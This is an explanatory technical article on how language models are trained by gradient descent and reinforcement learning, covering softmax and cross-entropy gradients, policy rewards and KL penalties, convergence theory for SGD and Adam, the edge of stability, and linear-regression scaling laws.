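# How gradient-based training shifts a model's outputs when the reward cannot be differentiated

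## Losses, gradients and rewards

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it by changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, in many small steps. For most of training, these steps reduce the model's error in predicting existing text, and calculus gives the direction of each step. Later, developers usually want outputs that existing text doesn't specify, such as code that passes its tests or answers that readers prefer. So they have the model write, score the result, and take steps that should raise the score, which is called the reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning. Developers can't directly differentiate the reward with respect to the parameters.

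Developers still use gradients to train a model when the reward cannot be differentiated. Understanding how they do this, and how it changes the model's writing, requires a few mathematical ideas, most of which are older than language models.

### From logits to outputs

The pieces of text are tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. For the text so far, the network computes one number per token in its vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

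p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. The exponential makes every probability positive, and the division makes them add up to one. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

To generate text, a sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities and appends it, the network computes fresh logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end. A complete text generated this way for a given prompt is an output. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, in the form that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives:

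π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y_1 | x) × π_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) × π_θ(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) × …

The prompt is x, the output is y, and θ is the set of all parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, written π_θ, and it is a distribution over outputs.

These products shrink fast as outputs get longer. An output of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens, so no computation can list them all.

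### Gradient descent and the delta rule

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is, and its gradient is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, pictures the loss as a landscape in the dark and the parameters as the position of a ball. Let the ball roll downhill a little, stop it, and let it roll again. In symbols, each parameter moves by

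θ_i ← θ_i − ε ∂L/∂θ_i

where L is the loss and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. To first order the loss falls by ε times the squared length of the gradient. The higher-order terms can undo this if ε is too big, and even with a small ε the ball may settle in a valley that isn't the deepest one.

The oldest useful case is a model with a single layer of weights. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff worked out its training rule at Stanford in 1960 and called it the delta rule; engineers also know it as least mean squares. The model multiplies inputs h by weights w and adds up the results, which gives the prediction w·h. With a target t and the loss ½(t − w·h)², the gradient is (w·h − t)h, that is, prediction minus target, times the input. So the update is

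w ← w + ε (t − w·h) h

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the weights 0.5 and −0.2, the target 1.5 and the learning rate 0.1. The prediction is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is 1.4 below the target. The first weight therefore goes up by 0.1 × 1.4 × 1 = 0.14 and the second by 0.1 × 1.4 × 2 = 0.28. The new weights are 0.64 and 0.08, the new prediction is 0.80, and the shortfall has halved to 0.7. The second weight moved twice as far because its input, and therefore its influence on the error, was twice as large. With a learning rate of 0.5, the same step would have moved the prediction to 3.6, which is further from the target than the original 0.1.

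The loss is an average over the many examples in a dataset. Calculating the full gradient at every step takes too much compute, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch. The estimate is noisy, but on average it equals the full gradient.

### Cross-entropy has the same gradient

Squared error suits a target that is a number. In next-token prediction the target is a token, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability that the model gives to the target. Both losses follow from the principle of choosing the parameters under which the observed data is most probable, called maximum likelihood. Hanada derives squared error from maximum likelihood by assuming that measurement errors follow a bell curve. For a softmax model, it gives cross-entropy directly.

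Written in terms of logits, the loss for one token is

L = −z_target + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The first term has derivative −1 for the target's logit and 0 for every other. The derivative of the second term with respect to z_i is exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is just the softmax probability p_i. Put together,

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − t_i

where t_i is 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest. This is prediction minus target again.

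In the toy vocabulary, let the second token be the target. The gradient is 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. A step of size 1 on the logits themselves changes them from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090, and the probabilities become 0.362, 0.551 and 0.087. The target's probability rises from 0.245 to 0.551, and nearly all of the increase comes from the first token, because each wrong token is pushed down in proportion to its current probability. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on editing facts in trained models, notes that the proportions among non-target tokens can also change, because cross-entropy has no term that preserves them. Here the first token goes from 7.4 times as probable as the third to 4.2 times, though the training example contained no information about either.

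Training changes logits only by changing weights. In the last layer of a language model, each token has its own weight vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the features h computed by the layers below. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) derives the gradient for token i's weight vector as (p_i − t_i)h. This is the delta rule again, applied separately to each token. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the end of the network to the beginning, to carry the same error signal to the remaining parameters.

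A target can also be derived from a gradient. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) takes the gradient g_i of any differentiable token loss with respect to the logits and subtracts it from the model's predicted probabilities p_i to define the implied target, p_i − g_i. A cross-entropy step towards this target changes the logits exactly as a step on the original loss would. Training with any such loss therefore amounts to moving the model towards a target for each token. A reward supplies no target, because it is a single number for a finished output and contains no information about what a better output would have looked like.

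### Reward, advantage and distance from the starting model

A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to output y for prompt x. Take the prompt "What is 7 × 8?" and suppose that the policy has only three outputs: "56" with probability 0.5, "54" with 0.3 and "It is 56." with 0.2. An exact-match scorer gives a reward of 1 to the string "56" and 0 to anything else. (The third output is correct and earns nothing. Scorers often miss what their designers wanted, and much of the trouble with reward training begins there.)

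Training tries to raise the expected reward, the average over outputs weighted by how often the policy produces them:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y)

with a further average over prompts. In the example it is 0.5. Since nobody can sum over all outputs of a real model, developers estimate it from a sample: Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes drawing prompts from a dataset, generating outputs from the current policy and averaging their rewards.

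The advantage of an output is its reward minus that average for the same prompt:

A(x, y) = r(x, y) − Σ_y′ π_θ(y′ | x) r(x, y′)

So "56" has an advantage of 0.5, and the other two outputs have −0.5 each. Advantages depend on the policy as well as the output. If training raises the probability of "56" to 0.8, the expected reward becomes 0.8 and the advantage of "56" drops to 0.2, although its reward is still 1. If every output for a prompt gets the same reward, high or low, all the advantages are zero.

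Developers often want to know how far training has moved the policy from the starting model, the model as it stood when reward training began. They usually keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model, and measure the gap with the KL divergence:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If training changes the three probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08, the divergence is about 0.19 (with natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.22, so the order matters, unlike with an ordinary distance. The sum is weighted by the new policy's probabilities, so the divergence grows large when the new policy favours outputs that were very unlikely under the reference model.

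Many training runs maximise J(θ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. To estimate the penalty, developers run the reference model on the policy's text and compare the log-probabilities that the two models assign to it. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the penalty is meant to keep outputs plausible under the model that training started from, and to avoid both a collapse onto a few outputs and the degenerate text that comes from optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model.

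### Two obstacles between the reward and the parameters

Backpropagation needs an unbroken chain of derivatives from the loss back to the parameters. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states that this requires the loss to be a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters. Training language models on a reward violates this condition in two places.

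The scorer is one place where differentiation fails. A unit test runs a program and returns pass or fail, and an exact match checks whether two strings are identical. Text changes in discrete steps, so there is no derivative to take between "56" and "57". Even if text could vary smoothly, a pass-or-fail score would be flat almost everywhere and jump at the remaining points, so its slope would be zero or undefined. When the scorer is a person picking one of two outputs, there is no formula to differentiate.

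The gradient path also breaks at the sampling step. A sampler for the toy vocabulary can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and return the first token if the number is below 0.665, the second if it lies between 0.665 and 0.910, and the third otherwise. Suppose the draw is 0.4. A tiny change in the logits moves the boundaries slightly, but the sampler still returns the first token, so the derivative of the result with respect to the logits is zero. If the draw were right at a boundary, the result would jump to a different token. In the terms of Schulman and colleagues, the sampled token "blocks" the path from the parameters to whatever follows it.

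Derivatives can pass through some random draws. A draw from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ is μ + σe, where e is standard noise, so increasing μ by a small amount moves the draw by exactly that amount. He and Wu (2026), however, note in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* that for common discrete variables no such method can be exact for every differentiable scorer.

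Suppose a variable Z takes only whole-number values, and a method estimates the gradient by multiplying the scorer's slope at the sampled value by a weight w(Z). No single weight function makes this estimate correct on average for every scorer. If the scorer is f(Z) = Z, its slope is 1, so the average weight must equal the derivative of the mean of Z, which in general isn't zero. If the scorer is f(Z) = sin(2πZ), it is zero at every whole number, so its expected value never changes and the true gradient is zero. But its slope at every whole number is 2π, so the average weight must be zero. The method fails because the true gradient depends on how the scorer's values differ between the points that can occur, and the slopes at those points don't determine these differences. Likewise, a scorer's slope at one token doesn't determine its value at another.

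This is why a learned reward model removes only the first obstacle. The model is a neural network fitted to human comparisons, so it has derivatives with respect to its inputs. But those inputs are sampled tokens, and the gradient can't pass back through the sampling step. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes two ways around this for diffusion language models, which predict many tokens in parallel. Some methods feed the reward model a continuous blend of tokens, which is unlike the text it learned to score. Others use the straight-through estimator, which keeps the sampled token in the forward pass and substitutes an invented derivative in the backward pass. He and Wu class both approaches as biased. In the best-known blending method, lowering the temperature reduces the bias but can make the gradient noisier. Neither approach helps when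 the reward comes from a unit test, because a test can't run a blend of programs.

The expected reward is still a smooth function of the parameters. In the multiplication example, it equals the probability of "56", which the softmax makes differentiable. The gradient therefore exists, but it can't be computed by backpropagating through a sampled output and its score. Policy gradient methods estimate it from sampled outputs and their rewards, without differentiating the scorer.

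### Where each signal is used

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning follows, using the same cross-entropy loss on a smaller set of prompts and example answers. In both stages every token has its own target, so a text of 200 tokens supplies 200 separate corrections. Neither obstacle arises, because the text is fixed in advance and the model doesn't sample any of it.

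Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next in many pipelines. People compare outputs, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the policy against it. The reward model scores only finished outputs, so the policy gets its reward at the last token. Lambert notes that many implementations treat the whole output as one action.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned scorer with a rule, such as a test suite for code or an answer checker for mathematics, so both obstacles apply in full. KL penalties are less common in RLVR than in RLHF, and Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning tasks turn them off. Without a KL penalty, the policy can move as far from the starting model as the reward pushes it.

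## What is proved about minimising a differentiable error

The theory of gradient descent, some of which is sixty years old, is most likely to apply to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where the loss is differentiable. How much it covers depends on the definition of "converges".

### Four meanings of "converges"

Convergence can mean that the loss settles at some value, the gradient shrinks to zero, the parameters approach a fixed point, or the loss approaches its lowest possible value, the global minimum. For neural networks, most theorems guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, although readers tend to assume that convergence refers to the global minimum.

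These meanings differ even in very small examples. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the target's logit exceeds the other's by w. The cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^(−w)). Under gradient descent on w, the loss approaches its lower bound of 0 and the gradient vanishes, but w keeps increasing without converging.

The opposite failure can occur with the loss ¼x⁴ − ½x², which has minima at x = −1 and x = 1. Its gradient, x³ − x, is also zero at x = 0, a local maximum between them. A run that starts at 0 therefore stays there, with its loss and parameter constant.

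*Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) uses "strong convergence" to mean that the parameters converge and "weak convergence" to mean bounds on the gradient or the loss. Researchers have proved weak convergence many times for Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Proofs of strong convergence are rare and need much more restrictive assumptions.

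### A quadratic loss, solved exactly

For a quadratic loss, every step has an exact formula. Put the minimum at zero and write

L(θ) = ½ Σ_i λ_i θ_i²

where λ_i is the curvature in direction i. The derivative is λ_i θ_i, so a step with learning rate ε gives

θ_i ← θ_i − ε λ_i θ_i = (1 − ε λ_i) θ_i

When gradient descent with step size ε minimises a quadratic bowl whose axes line up with the coordinates, the displacement from the minimum along axis i after k steps is (1 − ελ_i)^k times its starting value, where λ_i is the curvature along that axis. Any quadratic bowl can be brought into this form by rotating the coordinates, and the curvatures are then the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

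Suppose the loss has a steep direction with curvature 1 and a shallow one with curvature 0.01. Both errors start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The steep error halves at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 10^−30. The shallow error shrinks by a factor of only 0.995 per step, so about 61% of it remains. The loss has still fallen by 99.6%, from 0.505 to 0.0018, because the shallow direction contributes so little to it. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the parameters are close to the minimum.

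A higher learning rate would speed up the shallow direction, but the steep one limits how high it can go. The error shrinks only if 1 − ελ lies between −1 and 1, that is, if

ε < 2/λ

In the steep direction, the step size limit is 2. The error changes sign at every step on either side of this limit, shrinking by 10% per step at 1.9 and growing by 10% at 2.1, where after 100 steps it is nearly 14,000 times its original size. Even with a step size just below the limit, the error in the shallow direction takes about 230 steps to fall to 1% of its original size. Progress is slow because the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, called the condition number, is large.

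The same arithmetic applies to the delta-rule example with inputs 1 and 2, where the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5 and the limit on the learning rate is 2/5 = 0.4. A learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the shortfall by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is why it halved. A learning rate of 0.5 multiplies it by −1.5, which is why the prediction overshot.

### The descent lemma

Neural network losses aren't quadratic, so their curvature changes from point to point. Proofs usually assume a bound on the curvature instead of a known value. A loss is smooth with constant M if the gradients at any two points differ by at most M times the distance between the points.

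Move from θ to θ + d. The slope along the path starts at ∇L(θ)·d, and after a fraction s of the path it can have risen by at most sM‖d‖². The average of s over the path is ½, so

L(θ + d) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·d + ½M‖d‖²

Gradient descent sets d = −ε∇L(θ). Substituting this gives the descent lemma:

L(next) ≤ L(θ) − ε(1 − ½εM) ‖∇L(θ)‖²

If ε is below 2/M, the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. This is the same stability limit as for the quadratic, with the bound M in place of the largest curvature. At ε = 1/M, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2M).

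Over N such steps, the loss can't fall by more than the gap between its starting value L_0 and its lowest possible value L*, so the smallest squared gradient along the way is at most 2M(L_0 − L*)/N. This bound assumes nothing about the shape of the loss beyond its smoothness. It doesn't determine whether the small gradient occurs near a good minimum, a bad one or a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others.

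### Rates, with and without noise

Stronger conclusions need assumptions about the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is strongly convex with constant μ if it also curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. The table gives how many steps are enough to bring each quantity below a tolerance τ, ignoring constant factors. D is the distance from the starting point to the minimiser. The convex rates come from *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023), and the non-convex rates from *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013).

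| Smooth loss | Quantity below τ | Steps with exact gradients | Steps with noisy gradients, for small τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Squared distance to the minimiser | (M/μ) log(D²/τ) | Grows as 1/τ, times a logarithm |
| Convex | Loss minus its minimum | MD²/τ | Grows as 1/τ² |
| Non-convex | Squared gradient | M(L_0 − L*)/τ | Grows as 1/τ² |

For stochastic gradient descent, Ghadimi and Lan assume that the batch noise is zero on average and that its variance is at most σ². Repeating the descent argument with a noisy step gives, on average,

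L(next) ≤ L(θ) − ε(1 − ½εM) ‖∇L(θ)‖² + ½ε²Mσ²

For small ε, the useful part of the step is proportional to ε and the harm from noise is proportional to ε², so a low learning rate limits the harm but slows progress. In the steep direction of the quadratic above, gradient noise of variance 1 keeps the mean squared error at about 0.33 with a learning rate of 0.5, and at about 0.026 with a learning rate of 0.05, no matter how long training runs.

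For a run of N steps, Ghadimi and Lan cap the learning rate at 1/M and otherwise make it proportional to 1/√N. With the best constant, they get

(1/M) E‖∇L‖² ≤ MD_f²/N + 2D_f σ/√N, where D_f² = 2(L_0 − L*)/M

If M, D_f and σ are all 1, then after 10,000 steps the bound is 0.0001 from the initial gap plus 0.02 from the noise. Cutting the noise term by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many steps. The bound holds for a point drawn at random from the run, whereas developers keep the last one. (For convex losses there are bounds on the last iterate too, and one of them matches real learning-rate schedules well.)

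If the loss is also convex, the same kind of bound holds for L − L* under the same algorithm. Without convexity, standard theory guarantees at most a small gradient for a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which is far weaker than a guarantee that training finds the best model.

### Two routes to the global minimum

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, as a model with two weights shows. Let the prediction be w_1 w_2, the target 1 and the loss L = ½(w_1 w_2 − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly. If the loss were convex, their midpoint (0, 0) would fit perfectly too, but its loss is ½. Scaling one weight up and the other down by the same factor leaves the prediction unchanged, so the perfect fits include a whole curve, which also rules out strong convexity. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy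 Training* (2026) makes the same point about transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Their symmetries create directions in which the loss is flat, and using cross-entropy doesn't remove them.

A weaker assumption still leads to the global minimum. In 1963 Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz independently published what people now call the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition:

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ (L(θ) − L*) for every θ, with μ > 0

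The gradient may be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum. Combined with a descent-lemma step at ε = 1/M, this gives

L(next) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/M) (L(θ) − L*)

and the gap shrinks geometrically. The proof takes one line and doesn't need convexity: x² + 3 sin²x satisfies the condition although it curves downwards in places. Linear least squares always satisfies it, even when infinitely many solutions exist, with μ equal to the smallest non-zero curvature.

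In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) describe weaknesses of the condition they named in a 2016 article. The constant μ can be tiny. If M/μ is a billion, a million steps are guaranteed to close only 0.1% of the gap. The condition is also hard to verify, partly because a training loss is a sum over examples and the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. Finally, it can't hold everywhere for a standard neural network, because it would make every point with zero gradient a global minimum. The two-weight model, for example, has zero gradient at (0, 0) but fits badly there.

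The condition can still hold in part of the parameter space. For the two-weight model, a short calculation gives

½‖∇L‖² = (w_1² + w_2²) L

so the PL condition holds in any region that stays away from the origin. The general version, which Garrigos and Gower set out for squared error, replaces w_1² + w_2² with the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, where J contains the derivative of every prediction with respect to every parameter. This matrix is the neural tangent kernel. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number throughout training, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate drives the loss to zero.

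One way to keep that eigenvalue positive is to make the network very wide. When many parameters each contribute a little, tiny changes to all of them can fit the data, and the kernel hardly changes. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) gives a bound. If the smallest eigenvalue starts at λ_0 and the kernel changes by at most K per unit of distance, the eigenvalue stays above λ_0/2 as long as training stays within λ_0/(2K) of its starting point. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) likewise proves a PL inequality in a ball around well-chosen initial parameters. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) finds local PL regions for networks of finite width, but its result is for feedforward networks with squared loss. Karimi and colleagues list papers that relax the early requirements of great width, squared error and a perfect fit.

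No one has extended this proof to a production language model. The kernel has at least one row per target token, and its rank can't exceed the number of parameters. Language models usually train on more tokens than they have parameters, so the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is zero and the proof doesn't apply. Cross-entropy is another obstacle. For the two-token loss log(1 + e^(−w)), the squared gradient shrinks like e^(−2w) as w grows, while the loss shrinks like e^(−w), so no fixed μ works for all w. The weights would also have to stay close to their random initial values throughout a long pretraining run, which is hard to reconcile with the network learning useful internal features. Supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to the theory's assumptions, but a guarantee would still require a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue over the whole run.

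*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent and Adam fail to reach global minimisers in a class of deep-network training problems. This doesn't contradict the wide-network theorems, because the assumptions differ, but it shows that gradient descent alone doesn't guarantee reaching a global minimum.

### Adam

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient g and one of its squared gradient:

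m ← β_1 m + (1 − β_1) g

v ← β_2 v + (1 − β_2) g²

θ ← θ − ε m / (√v + a tiny constant)

Dividing by √v makes a parameter with small gradients move about as far as one with large gradients. This helps with problems like the quadratic that is steep in one direction and shallow in another, but it also makes the original convergence proof fail.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a counterexample with one parameter x between −1 and 1. The loss cycles through Cx, −x and −x, where C > 2. The losses over a full cycle add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1. The counterexample uses β_1 = 0 and β_2 = 1/(1 + C²).

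Take C = 3, which makes β_2 = 0.1. Once v has settled into its cycle, it is about 8.21 at the gradient of 3, and 1.72 and 1.07 at the two gradients of −1. In units of the learning rate, Adam moves left by 3/√8.21 = 1.05 and then right by 0.76 and 0.97. It therefore moves 0.68 to the right in every cycle, and x ends up at +1, the worst point available. Plain gradient descent would move left by 3 and right by 2 per cycle. Adam fails here because the rare, informative gradient also increases v, and Adam divides that gradient by √v.

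Reddi and colleagues also proved that such a problem exists for every fixed pair with β_1 < √β_2, which includes the usual defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. They traced the error in Adam's original proof to an assumption that its effective learning rates never increase. Their variant, AMSGrad, enforces this by dividing by the largest v so far. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) reported an issue in AMSGrad's proof.

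Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that the counterexample to Adam's convergence chooses a problem after fixing β_1 and β_2, whereas developers tune these settings for a given problem. They prove that, for a fixed problem, Adam's gradients become small if β_2 is above a threshold that depends on the problem. If the gradient noise persists at points where the full gradient is zero, Adam reaches only a neighbourhood of such points, and the neighbourhood shrinks as β_2 approaches 1. They also prove that Adam can diverge to infinity when β_2 is small, so the tuning is necessary.

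The threshold rises with the number of mini-batches n in the dataset, so smaller batches need a larger β_2. Zhang and colleagues reproduce measurements that agree with this. For a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best β_2 was 0.999 at a batch size of 64, 0.99 at 512 and 0.95 at 2,048.

The theorem doesn't cover a β_2 of 0.95, which is common for language models. It requires 1 − β_2 to be of the order of 1/n⁵, where n is the number of mini-batches. For a thousand mini-batches, that is 10^−15, up to a constant. The paper doesn't claim that this power is tight. For now, the proof supports increasing β_2 but doesn't help with choosing its value.

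Other recent proofs do not assume a smooth loss, since the losses of many networks have kinks. A small gradient is then the wrong target, because the slope of a function such as |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) and Liu's *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) use weaker criteria. Liu's criterion is met when the gradients at nearby points average to nearly zero.

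Both papers allow noise with infinite variance, which Ghadimi and Lan's assumption excludes. Liu analyses Adam in its original form. When the noise has finite variance, Liu gets a rate of 1/T^(2/13) after T steps, so a tenfold improvement takes about three million times as many steps. The proof relies on multiplying the learning rate by a new random number at every step. Liu leaves open how to prove a rate for a constant learning rate or any other practical schedule.

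*Gluon* (2025) proves convergence rates for a family of newer optimisers that includes Muon, which treats each layer's weights as a block. The fastest of these rates require a layer-wise Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition to hold over the whole parameter space.

### The edge of stability

The descent lemma suggests keeping the learning rate ε below 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss, but this rule fails for real networks. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracked the sharpness while training networks with exact, full-batch gradients. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/ε, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. On a quadratic, gradient descent diverges when the sharpness exceeds 2/ε. In these networks, the parameters began to oscillate and the loss stopped falling at every step, but it kept falling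 over longer stretches while the sharpness hovered around 2/ε.

When the experimenters lowered the learning rate, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new limit. So a developer can't satisfy the lemma by measuring the sharpness early and choosing a learning rate to suit, because the sharpness later adjusts to that rate.

The parameters stay bounded because the curvature isn't constant. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a mechanism that Damian and colleagues proposed in 2023. Let x be the size of the oscillation along the sharpest direction and S the sharpness. The oscillation adds about ½Sx² to the loss. The gradient of this term includes ½x²∇S, so gradient descent pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, more strongly as the oscillation grows. Once S drops below 2/ε, the oscillation shrinks, the push disappears and S can rise again.

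Gradient descent on the loss ¼x⁴ − ½x² can exceed the stability limit and remain bounded. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses a quartic with the same curvature, 3x² − 1. At the minimum x = 1 the curvature is 2, so the stability limit is a learning rate of 1. At a learning rate of 1.1, gradient descent on a quadratic with curvature 2 would diverge. On the quartic, it has a stable cycle between x = 0.81 and x = 1.12, where the curvatures are 0.99 and 2.74, on either side of the curvature limit for this learning rate, 2/1.1 = 1.82. The loss on this cycle stays within 0.03 of its minimum of −0.25.

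All of this is consistent with the descent lemma, which gives a sufficient condition for the loss to fall at every step. At the edge of stability, that condition fails and the loss sometimes rises. Neither the lemma nor the convergence rates derived from it can explain why training works there.

So far, a mixture of experiments and partial proofs has replaced it. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a rigorous analysis of a simple function built for the purpose. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes 2/ε as a universal threshold for full-batch gradient descent and derives it from a function of consecutive parameter values. In *The Road Taken* (2026), however, a small image classifier trained by plain gradient descent sat slightly above the threshold, and other optimisers, including Adam, had their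 own offsets. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that batch size and momentum also shift the limit. Language models train with Adam on mini-batches, so the exact figure of 2/ε shouldn't be expected to apply to them.

### Which assumptions large training runs meet

| Result | Main assumptions | Does large-model training meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution of the quadratic | Constant curvature | No, except as an approximation over short distances |
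| Descent lemma: the loss falls at every step | Learning rate below 2/M | Often not; in full-batch experiments the sharpness rises to the limit |
| Convex rates: the loss approaches its global minimum | Convex loss | No; symmetries of the network rule it out |
| Strongly convex rates: the parameters settle | Upward curvature in every direction | No; there are flat directions |
| Ghadimi and Lan: small gradient at a randomly chosen step | Smooth loss, unbiased gradients of bounded variance, learning rate below 2/M | Partly; random batches give unbiased gradients, but the smoothness and variance bounds are unverified |
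| PL rate: the loss approaches its global minimum | PL condition everywhere | No; there are points with zero gradient and a bad fit |
| Wide networks: the loss approaches its global minimum | Kernel eigenvalue stays positive near initialisation | Not established; the usual proof fails when target tokens outnumber parameters |
| Zhang and colleagues: Adam gets near points with zero gradient | Smooth losses, β_2 above a threshold, learning rate falling as 1/√k at step k | Unknown for β_2, since the threshold isn't known; schedules usually differ |
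| Liu: Adam without smoothness | Bounded gradients, randomly scaled learning rate | No; practical schedules have no such random scaling |

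## How well simple models predict large training runs

The guarantees in the previous section don't cover the pretraining of a large language model, but researchers can still predict a good deal about it. They write down a model simple enough to solve, fit its constants to small training runs and compare its predictions with larger runs. They usually predict the test loss, which is the average cross-entropy on text the network didn't train on. This loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add parameters, data and compute, and a model as simple as linear regression also produces such a curve.

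### A power law from linear regression

Suppose the inputs have a huge number of features, and the variance of the nth feature is proportional to 1/n^q. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) gives word frequencies as a real example, since a few words are very common and most are rare. In linear regression with squared error, the variance of a feature is also the curvature of the loss in that direction, so the curvature is Q/n^q for some constant Q. Suppose also that the nth direction contributes P/n^p to the initial loss, with p > 1 so that the contributions have a finite sum.

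A model with N parameters can learn only N directions. Let these be the N steepest. The others contribute

Σ_{n>N} P/n^p ≈ P / ((p − 1) N^(p−1))

and no amount of training removes this. In the N directions that the model can learn, the exact quadratic solution applies. After K steps with learning rate ε, the contribution of direction n has shrunk by the factor (1 − εQ/n^q)^(2K), which is roughly exp(−2εQK/n^q). The factor is close to 0 in steep directions and close to 1 in shallow ones, and the changeover lies near direction (2εQK)^(1/q). Training therefore works outwards from the steep directions, and the part it hasn't reached yet is proportional to K^(−(p−1)/q).

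For example, let P = 1, p = 2, q = 1 and εQ = 0.5. With 2 parameters, the error only falls from 0.396 after 10 steps to 0.395 after 100, because nearly all of it lies in directions the model doesn't have. With 100 parameters, the error falls from 0.096 after 10 steps to 0.014 after 100.

If every step uses a fresh batch of fixed size, the number of steps is proportional to the number of training tokens D. Adding an irreducible loss E, which remains even with unlimited parameters and data, gives

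L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where α = p − 1 and β = (p − 1)/q. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to language models in 2022. Researchers now name it after Chinchilla, a larger model that Hoffmann's team trained afterwards to test the predicted balance between model size and data.

Theorems support the loose argument above. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the regression error when stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses each example once. The bounds match up to a constant factor for every finite model size and dataset size. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* extends the result to several passes over the data. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives the whole loss curve under any learning-rate schedule and uses the result to fit and predict the loss curves of language models with 0.1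 to 1 billion parameters.

### How far Chinchilla's formula extrapolates

Developers use Chinchilla's formula to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget, a bigger model must be trained on fewer tokens. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the fitting procedure, which compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses using a Huber loss. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. The procedure runs the optimiser from every point on a grid of 4,500 combinations of the formula's five constants and keeps the best result.

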